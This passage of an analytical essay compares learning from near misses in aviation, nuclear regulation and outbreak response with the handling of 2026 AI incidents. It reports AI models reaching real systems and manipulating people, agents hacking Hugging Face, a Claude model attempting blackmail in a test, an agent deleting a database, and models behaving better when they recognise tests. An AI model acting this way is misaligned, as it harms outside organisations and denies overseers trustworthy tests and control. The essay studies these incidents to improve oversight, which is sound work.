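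Anthropic learned of the January incident about seven months after it happened, so its own monitoring cannot have ended it. The model's access presumably ended when the test did. The thorough search in August is good evidence that the company can investigate past incidents, but not much evidence about whether it could stop one in progress.

Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later retreated from the letter. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

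The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, and a model given a false description of its situation has some excuse for acting on it. But the error does not explain everything the models did once they were connected. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that they had manipulated people on the internet. A company that repairs only the connection has fixed the cause that was easiest to fix, much as NASA's engineers did when they added putty to the shuttle's joints.

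Benton compared these incidents with a worse one, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He thought it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had not had an equally severe incident. This is his judgement of the odds. He had worked at Anthropic, but he was also explaining why he had decided to leave it for METR.

### Does gradual release build safety?

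AI developers often defend releasing models in stages. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI argued that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. In this view, AI improves in small steps, each of which reveals problems that developers would not have found in a laboratory and gives society time to adapt. The GPT-4o episode fits this view, because OpenAI then began testing for a fault it had previously overlooked.

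Amodei makes a related case for Anthropic in the reply that Mowshowitz reproduced. He describes a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible development is possible and pressures its rivals to match it. Mowshowitz also took him to be saying that the right number of mistakes is not zero. That view is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and teach something, but harder to defend when a mistake could not be reversed.

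The security researcher Johann Rehberger drew a more worrying conclusion from the same kind of experience, arguing in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. He applied Diane Vaughan's idea about the Challenger accident to companies that let AI agents act with little supervision. He pointed out that the output of AI models is unreliable and that attackers can influence it, yet people become more willing to trust an agent with the next task each time it works without a disaster.

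Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, took up the argument and predicted in January 2026 that coding agents were due for their own Challenger disaster. He admitted that he ran agents with far too much access to his computer, and that each time nothing went wrong, he felt that doing so was fine.

Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance, applies when people depart from a standard. In computer security, one such standard is that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. An employee who gives an agent access to everything for convenience departs from that standard, and a month without trouble makes this feel normal. Developers can also depart from it. Mowshowitz lists among Anthropic's disclosures a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A single case does not show that a company has come to accept the practice, and disclosing it suggests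 that the company has not.

OpenAI and Rehberger disagree more about how much developers can learn from today's models than about the models themselves. Gradual release is a good way to find faults that are common, visible and not too harmful, because developers see many examples and can check whether a repair works. It is poorly suited to rare faults that cause irreversible damage the first time, and it works less well when a new model has abilities that its predecessors lacked. OpenAI's argument depends on the steps between models being small, but Anthropic treated a sudden change as a real possibility in its risk report.

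Rehberger's argument shares a weakness with Vaughan's study of Challenger, because many people take risks with computers for years without a disaster. Companies may also gain enough from agents to justify some losses. His case is stronger on access than on outcomes, since a company can count the agents that have more access than they need without waiting for any of them to do harm.

### Would a warning shot prompt action?

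In debates about AI risk, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action. Some people expect warning shots to make governments and companies more careful. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned this in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), drawing on the early months of COVID-19.

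Krakovna considered a future in which AI improves gradually, giving people time to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem. She argued that governments had all of these opportunities before COVID-19 and that most did not use them. The lessons of SARS did not carry over well to COVID-19, and she thought advanced AI might likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that made old precautions less effective.

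She noted that Western countries also had at least a month's warning from China, and that most did not use it to build up testing or supplies. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than influenza, so anyone who acted in time risked looking foolish. She saw little reason to expect governments to prepare better for a less familiar danger when they had failed to take cheap precautions against a familiar one.

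The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a different reason for pessimism in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He described a 1960s experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only 10% of those sitting with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even for people who had already noticed the smoke. Yudkowsky expected no event to do this for advanced AI.

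The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than either analogy, and they prompted some action. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. She also wrote that the incidents, together with faster progress, had persuaded some researchers and industry leaders that AI development should soon slow down. According to the forum user DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to prepare for a slowdown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives.

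Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had also begun giving a team of outside evaluators from METR access similar to that of its own employees. It had promised stronger outside assessment the month before, soon after disclosing the fourth incident, although the timing does not prove that the incidents were the reason.

However, development as a whole did not slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that METR found the company was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though Amodei had called for a slower pace. Training can slow in one area while overall progress speeds up, especially when AI systems do more of the research. But a warning shot can lead to a specific repair without changing the decisions that made the incident likely.

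Krakovna may have been too pessimistic about whether anyone would react, since companies and their employees did. It is too early to tell whether the reaction will last. Taiwan and Canada both suffered badly from SARS, but the changes Taiwan made to its preparations lasted 17 years, while Canada's preparations decayed. The AI incidents so far have hurt far fewer people than SARS did, which makes them easier to forget.

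### Where AI incidents differ from outbreaks

SARS was essentially the same disease in June 2003 as in March, so health workers could apply what they had learned. AI developers replace their models within months, so a year of safe use may cover several models that a company no longer offers, each with different abilities. The record is most useful for judging safeguards that stay the same across models, such as limits on what an agent can reach.

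Unlike viruses, AI models may also behave better when tested than in ordinary use, and they sometimes produce text showing that they have recognized a test. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that this could weaken the results of Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic itself listed it as a limitation in August. Cotra added that when companies report good results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Good results could therefore be most misleading for the most capable models.

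Developers are also the main source of information about their own incidents, much as governments were about outbreaks before SARS. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company had a legitimate reason, since it wanted to avoid helping its competitors, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it. Outside scrutiny still helped, because Anthropic found the fourth cybersecurity incident only while preparing material for METR.

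In other ways, AI is much easier to study than an outbreak. A developer can place the same model in the same situation thousands of times and count how often it causes harm, whereas nobody could rerun the SARS epidemic to find out how often it would have become a pandemic. The developer can also repeat the trial with a safeguard switched off, which no health ministry could ethically do, to learn whether the safeguard or the model's weakness had prevented the harm. The results are reliable only if the trial closely imitates the original situation, because a model that recognizes it as a test might behave differently.

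Developers can also correct their systems faster than governments can rebuild hospitals. Once OpenAI had decided to withdraw its update, it did so for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. But a new fault can reach those people just as quickly, and a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its files, since anyone who downloaded them can keep using it.

People can also misread AI incidents as worse than they were. In 2023, newspapers around the world reported that an AI-controlled American drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The air force colonel who had told the story then explained that it was a thought experiment and that no such simulation had taken place. In 2025, some reports of a laboratory test in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional engineer gave readers the impression that the engineer was real.

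OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 had a similar effect. In February 2019 the company held back the full version of this early text generator because it feared misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode to mock later warnings, and OpenAI now describes its approach as unusually cautious for the model's apparent power. The decision may have been sensible given what the company knew, just as it was sensible to prepare for a severe influenza pandemic in 2009. False alarms about AI could do more damage than those about storms, because the public learns about most AI dangers from the companies that sell the systems and a small number of outside researchers.

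## What helps institutions treat a near miss as a warning?

Evidence from NASA and American airlines shows that people notice near misses more often when their leaders put safety first, and learn more from near misses when the danger is already familiar. Aviation and nuclear regulators run systems for finding near misses that would otherwise be mistaken for successes. Health agencies have some similar tools, but laws on AI incidents mostly cover events that have already caused harm.

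### Safety climate at NASA

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had found that people rate a lucky manager about as highly as a successful one. With Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and Edward Rogers of NASA, they later looked for conditions that help people notice such luck. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* used NASA's database of problems on unmanned missions, covering 1989 to 2010 according to Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014).

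NASA staff reported near misses at a higher rate when the agency had a stronger safety climate, meaning that leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency. They also reported more when a project had higher stakes, and the two conditions reinforced each other. Because more reports could mean that more near misses were happening, researchers also ran laboratory experiments, in which both conditions again made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

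NASA staff were reporting few near misses when the shuttle Columbia launched. Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without destroying it. Madsen said that talking about safety is not enough, because employees are very good at noticing what their managers really value. By that reasoning, a health minister who praises vigilance while cutting the number of contact tracers will probably receive few reports of near misses.

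Noticing a problem is only a first step, since NASA knew about the damage to Challenger's O-rings for years and kept flying.

### Which near misses airlines learned from

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) tested whether 64 American airlines became safer after near misses between 1990 and 2007. They statistically compared each airline with its own record at other times. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses with obvious danger, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings.

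Madsen explained in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* that airlines learned from near misses in recognized categories that had caused accidents before. They did not improve after near misses that seemed harmless, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should be standing still, an example from a press release on Newswise.

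Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 shows how institutions can miss a warning. On 5 March 2000, the plane landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach, ran through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had used this kind of approach before without trouble, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737, and each safe landing had made the risky practice seem more normal.

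A weakness of the airline study is that some of the near misses that seemed harmless may have been harmless. Airlines would then have had little to correct, and their accident records would not have improved whatever they learned. Still, governments showed a similar pattern in pandemic planning, taking influenza, a known cause of pandemics, more seriously than coronaviruses.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

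On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

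The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, was a response to that accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it. But NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to confess their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report.
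2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they remove identifying details and alert an organization that can fix it.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event and select some for closer study. They may telephone the person who sent a report to clarify details.
4. NASA removes the names, returns the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of the report, and destroys the original.
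5. The anonymous version of each selected report goes into a public database.

The FAA also offers limited immunity. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have sent the report within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. Confidentiality has limits too. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

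NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. Since 1976 it has received over 2.3 million and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, for example, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA cannot order such changes, and Tamuz's account of the turbulence behind Boeing 757s shows that a warning can fail to reach anyone who will act on it. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The reports are good evidence that people will admit mistakes under these conditions, but weaker evidence that admitting them makes flying safer.

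### Measuring how close a reactor came to an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its Accident Sequence Precursor program to estimate how likely an event at a reactor was to end in core damage. A review committee had recommended in 1978 that regulators make more use of operating experience, and the NRC set up the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Nuclear plant operators must report certain events to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so this system differs greatly from voluntary reporting in aviation. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the NRC's review process. A national laboratory compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of power or failed safety equipment, and screens out about 85%. An NRC analyst examines the rest and may use a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions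 to show that an event posed little risk. If the event might have been serious, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that plant to match what happened and calculates the probability of core damage. Other staff check the result, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment, and the NRC publishes the analysis.

Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it could not have worked since the previous test. If the backup generator was also out of service for maintenance for five days that month, the plant had neither generator on those days. The NRC would count that risk even if the plant didn't need a generator then and so nobody noticed.

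The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes an event as a "precursor" if the probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, was at least one in a million. The threshold is higher for some events in which the reactor shuts down. An event that reaches one in 1,000 is a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress.

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing cracks when they happened to find a football-sized hole nearby in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had left deposits of boric acid, which had eaten through more than 6 inches (about 17 cm) of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained. It had held back the reactor's pressure, although it was not designed to, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

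The reactor had been running without any visible problem, but NRC analysts estimated that the probability of core damage had risen by 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170. That is six times the threshold for a significant precursor. If a plant normally has a one in 100,000 chance of core damage each year, the increase equals the risk from 600 years of ordinary operation. The estimate also covers other faults that inspectors found at the plant, including emergency pumps that might have failed and a drain that might have clogged.

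After the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a task force made 51 recommendations. NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* reports that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had not properly reviewed experience at other reactors. The NRC then tightened its inspections and reorganized how it shares lessons between plants, and many plants installed reactor lids made of more resistant alloys. But Davis-Besse had already had a significant precursor in 1985, when it lost the water supply to its steam generators and the probability of core damage was one in 100. The faults were different, so the analysis of the 1985 event might not have revealed the corrosion, but it also did not prevent the plant from neglecting safety again.

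The calculations also show why counting events can mislead. For 2024, the NRC identified 10 precursors, nine of them from the 165 reports it screened and one from an inspection. It identified 74 over the previous ten years, the fewest in any decade of the program, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A count of contained outbreaks likewise doesn't show how much risk each one posed.

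### Outbreak reviews and the 7-1-7 target

In 2021, Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, and his colleagues proposed a target called 7-1-7. The target is for health workers to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day and complete the early response within another seven. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study from Thailand, notes that WHO has adopted the target in its work program.

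WHO also uses it in early action reviews, which take place during an outbreak. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit*, the results can inform later reviews during and after the response. Uganda held an early action review on 8 and 9 July 2026, after Bundibugyo virus had crossed the border from the Congo. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* describes how the health ministry, WHO and other agencies examined nine parts of the response, from laboratories to logistics. They measured time from when the first confirmed patient entered Uganda. That is a fair way to judge Uganda, but it leaves out the weeks when the virus was probably spreading unnoticed in the Congo.

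*How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (7-1-7 Alliance, 2026) covers more than 1,600 outbreaks and reports that the most common problem was that patients sought care late. In Zambia, 60% of cholera outbreaks met the whole target, compared with 33% of outbreaks of mpox and unfamiliar hazards. The Zambian figures cover only 35 outbreaks, but the difference fits the airline study, in which people handled familiar dangers better. In Thailand, none of the outbreaks in hotels met the target.

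The alliance, which promotes 7-1-7, concludes that countries get better when they study their own responses. The clearest before-and-after evidence is about record-keeping. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that officials in South Sudan had complete dates for two of the nine outbreaks they assessed from before the target was adopted, and for seven of nine afterwards. Officials need complete dates to tell whether a response was fast, but having them does not make a response faster.

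A review also needs to measure more than speed. None of the three targets requires the early estimate of θ, the share of transmission without symptoms, that Fraser and colleagues recommended in 2004. A country could therefore meet all three and still be unprepared for a virus that spreads without symptoms.

### Do AI reporting rules cover near misses?

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, accepts events involving "harm or near harm". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches the news for AI incidents and for "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to one. Both collections include near misses, but they depend mainly on published reports, so they leave out whatever a company notices and doesn't disclose.

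Laws can require companies to report internal incidents, but they define those incidents more narrowly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. Developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights, the files that make it work, counts only if it results in death or injury.

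The fourth kind, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' computer systems would probably not qualify unless the models had also deceived Anthropic in this way or somebody had been hurt.

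The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". It defines these as incidents that have led to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, signed by many leading developers, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. The code mentions near misses as a reason for a company to reassess a model's risks, which is useful but weaker than a duty to report each one.

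| System | Main source of reports | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News stories and public submissions | Included as "near harm" |
| OECD monitor | Automated news searches | Included as "hazards" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers | Some security breaches; near misses can prompt a new risk assessment |

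A regulator that relied only on these legal reports would learn mostly from failures. It would be worse off than the airlines, which at least learned from near misses when the danger was obvious.

### Blame, confidentiality and too many reports

People report less when they expect punishment, but immunity can also distort what they report. The FAA warns that some pilots may file reports to reduce their culpability, and that many others never report. NASA does not investigate most of the reports, and the FAA, like Tamuz, advises against using them to measure trends. They are better for identifying hazards to study further.

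The NRC reduces the problem of blame in another way, by measuring danger without first deciding who was at fault. Its analysts can count the risk from a broken pump even if nobody did anything wrong. The commission still punishes serious violations, and it fined Davis-Besse's operator more than $5 million.

Confidentiality would be harder to arrange for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can hide who sent a report by removing a few details. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an accurate description of an incident might identify the company. California keeps AI incident reports out of public records and plans to publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027. This may encourage companies to be frank, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether anyone fixed the problem.

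Broader definitions also produce more reports than people can read. Madsen cites research that found crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. In South Sudan, officials received 414,057 alerts of possible health events after August 2023 and confirmed nine outbreaks, or about one for every 46,000 alerts. Institutions therefore have to screen reports, but people who screen by what has caused disasters before will tend to discard unfamiliar events. The NRC partly guards against this by letting reviewers keep any event they think could have led to core damage.

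Even a complete count of near misses can be ambiguous. In one month, researchers recorded 21 occasions at Atlanta's airport when aircraft on the ground were within three seconds of a possible collision, and five at Memphis. But Atlanta had so much more traffic that the rate at Memphis was nearly four times as high. Madsen and colleagues asked whether such figures mean that an airport is more dangerous or that its staff are better at moving aircraft close together. Nobody can tell from the number of near misses alone, so somebody has to examine how each one ended.

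### What should a review ask?

A review of a near miss should establish what stopped the outbreak, whether the same thing would stop a worse one, and what part luck played. The findings are often uncomfortable even when the outbreak was contained.

| Question | SARS in 2003 | Davis-Besse in 2002 | Replit's deleted database in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped it? | Isolation and contact tracing | A steel lining that held until workers found the hole | A function for restoring data |
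| Would that stop a worse case? | Not a virus that spreads widely before symptoms | Not reliably, because the lining was not designed for the pressure | Not if the agent had published the data |
| What was luck? | Patients were barely infectious before they fell ill | Workers found the hole while repairing something else | The damage was reversible |

Reviewers should answer the question about a worse case with numbers where they can, such as how many more patients the hospitals could have isolated. They should also describe the worse case before judging the response, because it is tempting to choose one the existing defences could handle.

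Who carries out the review also matters. In aviation, NASA collects the reports because it has no power to punish pilots. When the NRC moved its precursor program to its research office in 1998, the commissioners insisted that the work stay independent of the staff who license reactors. A health ministry or an AI company that reviews its own record lacks that independence, so outside reviewers need enough access to check its findings, including access to its records of near misses.
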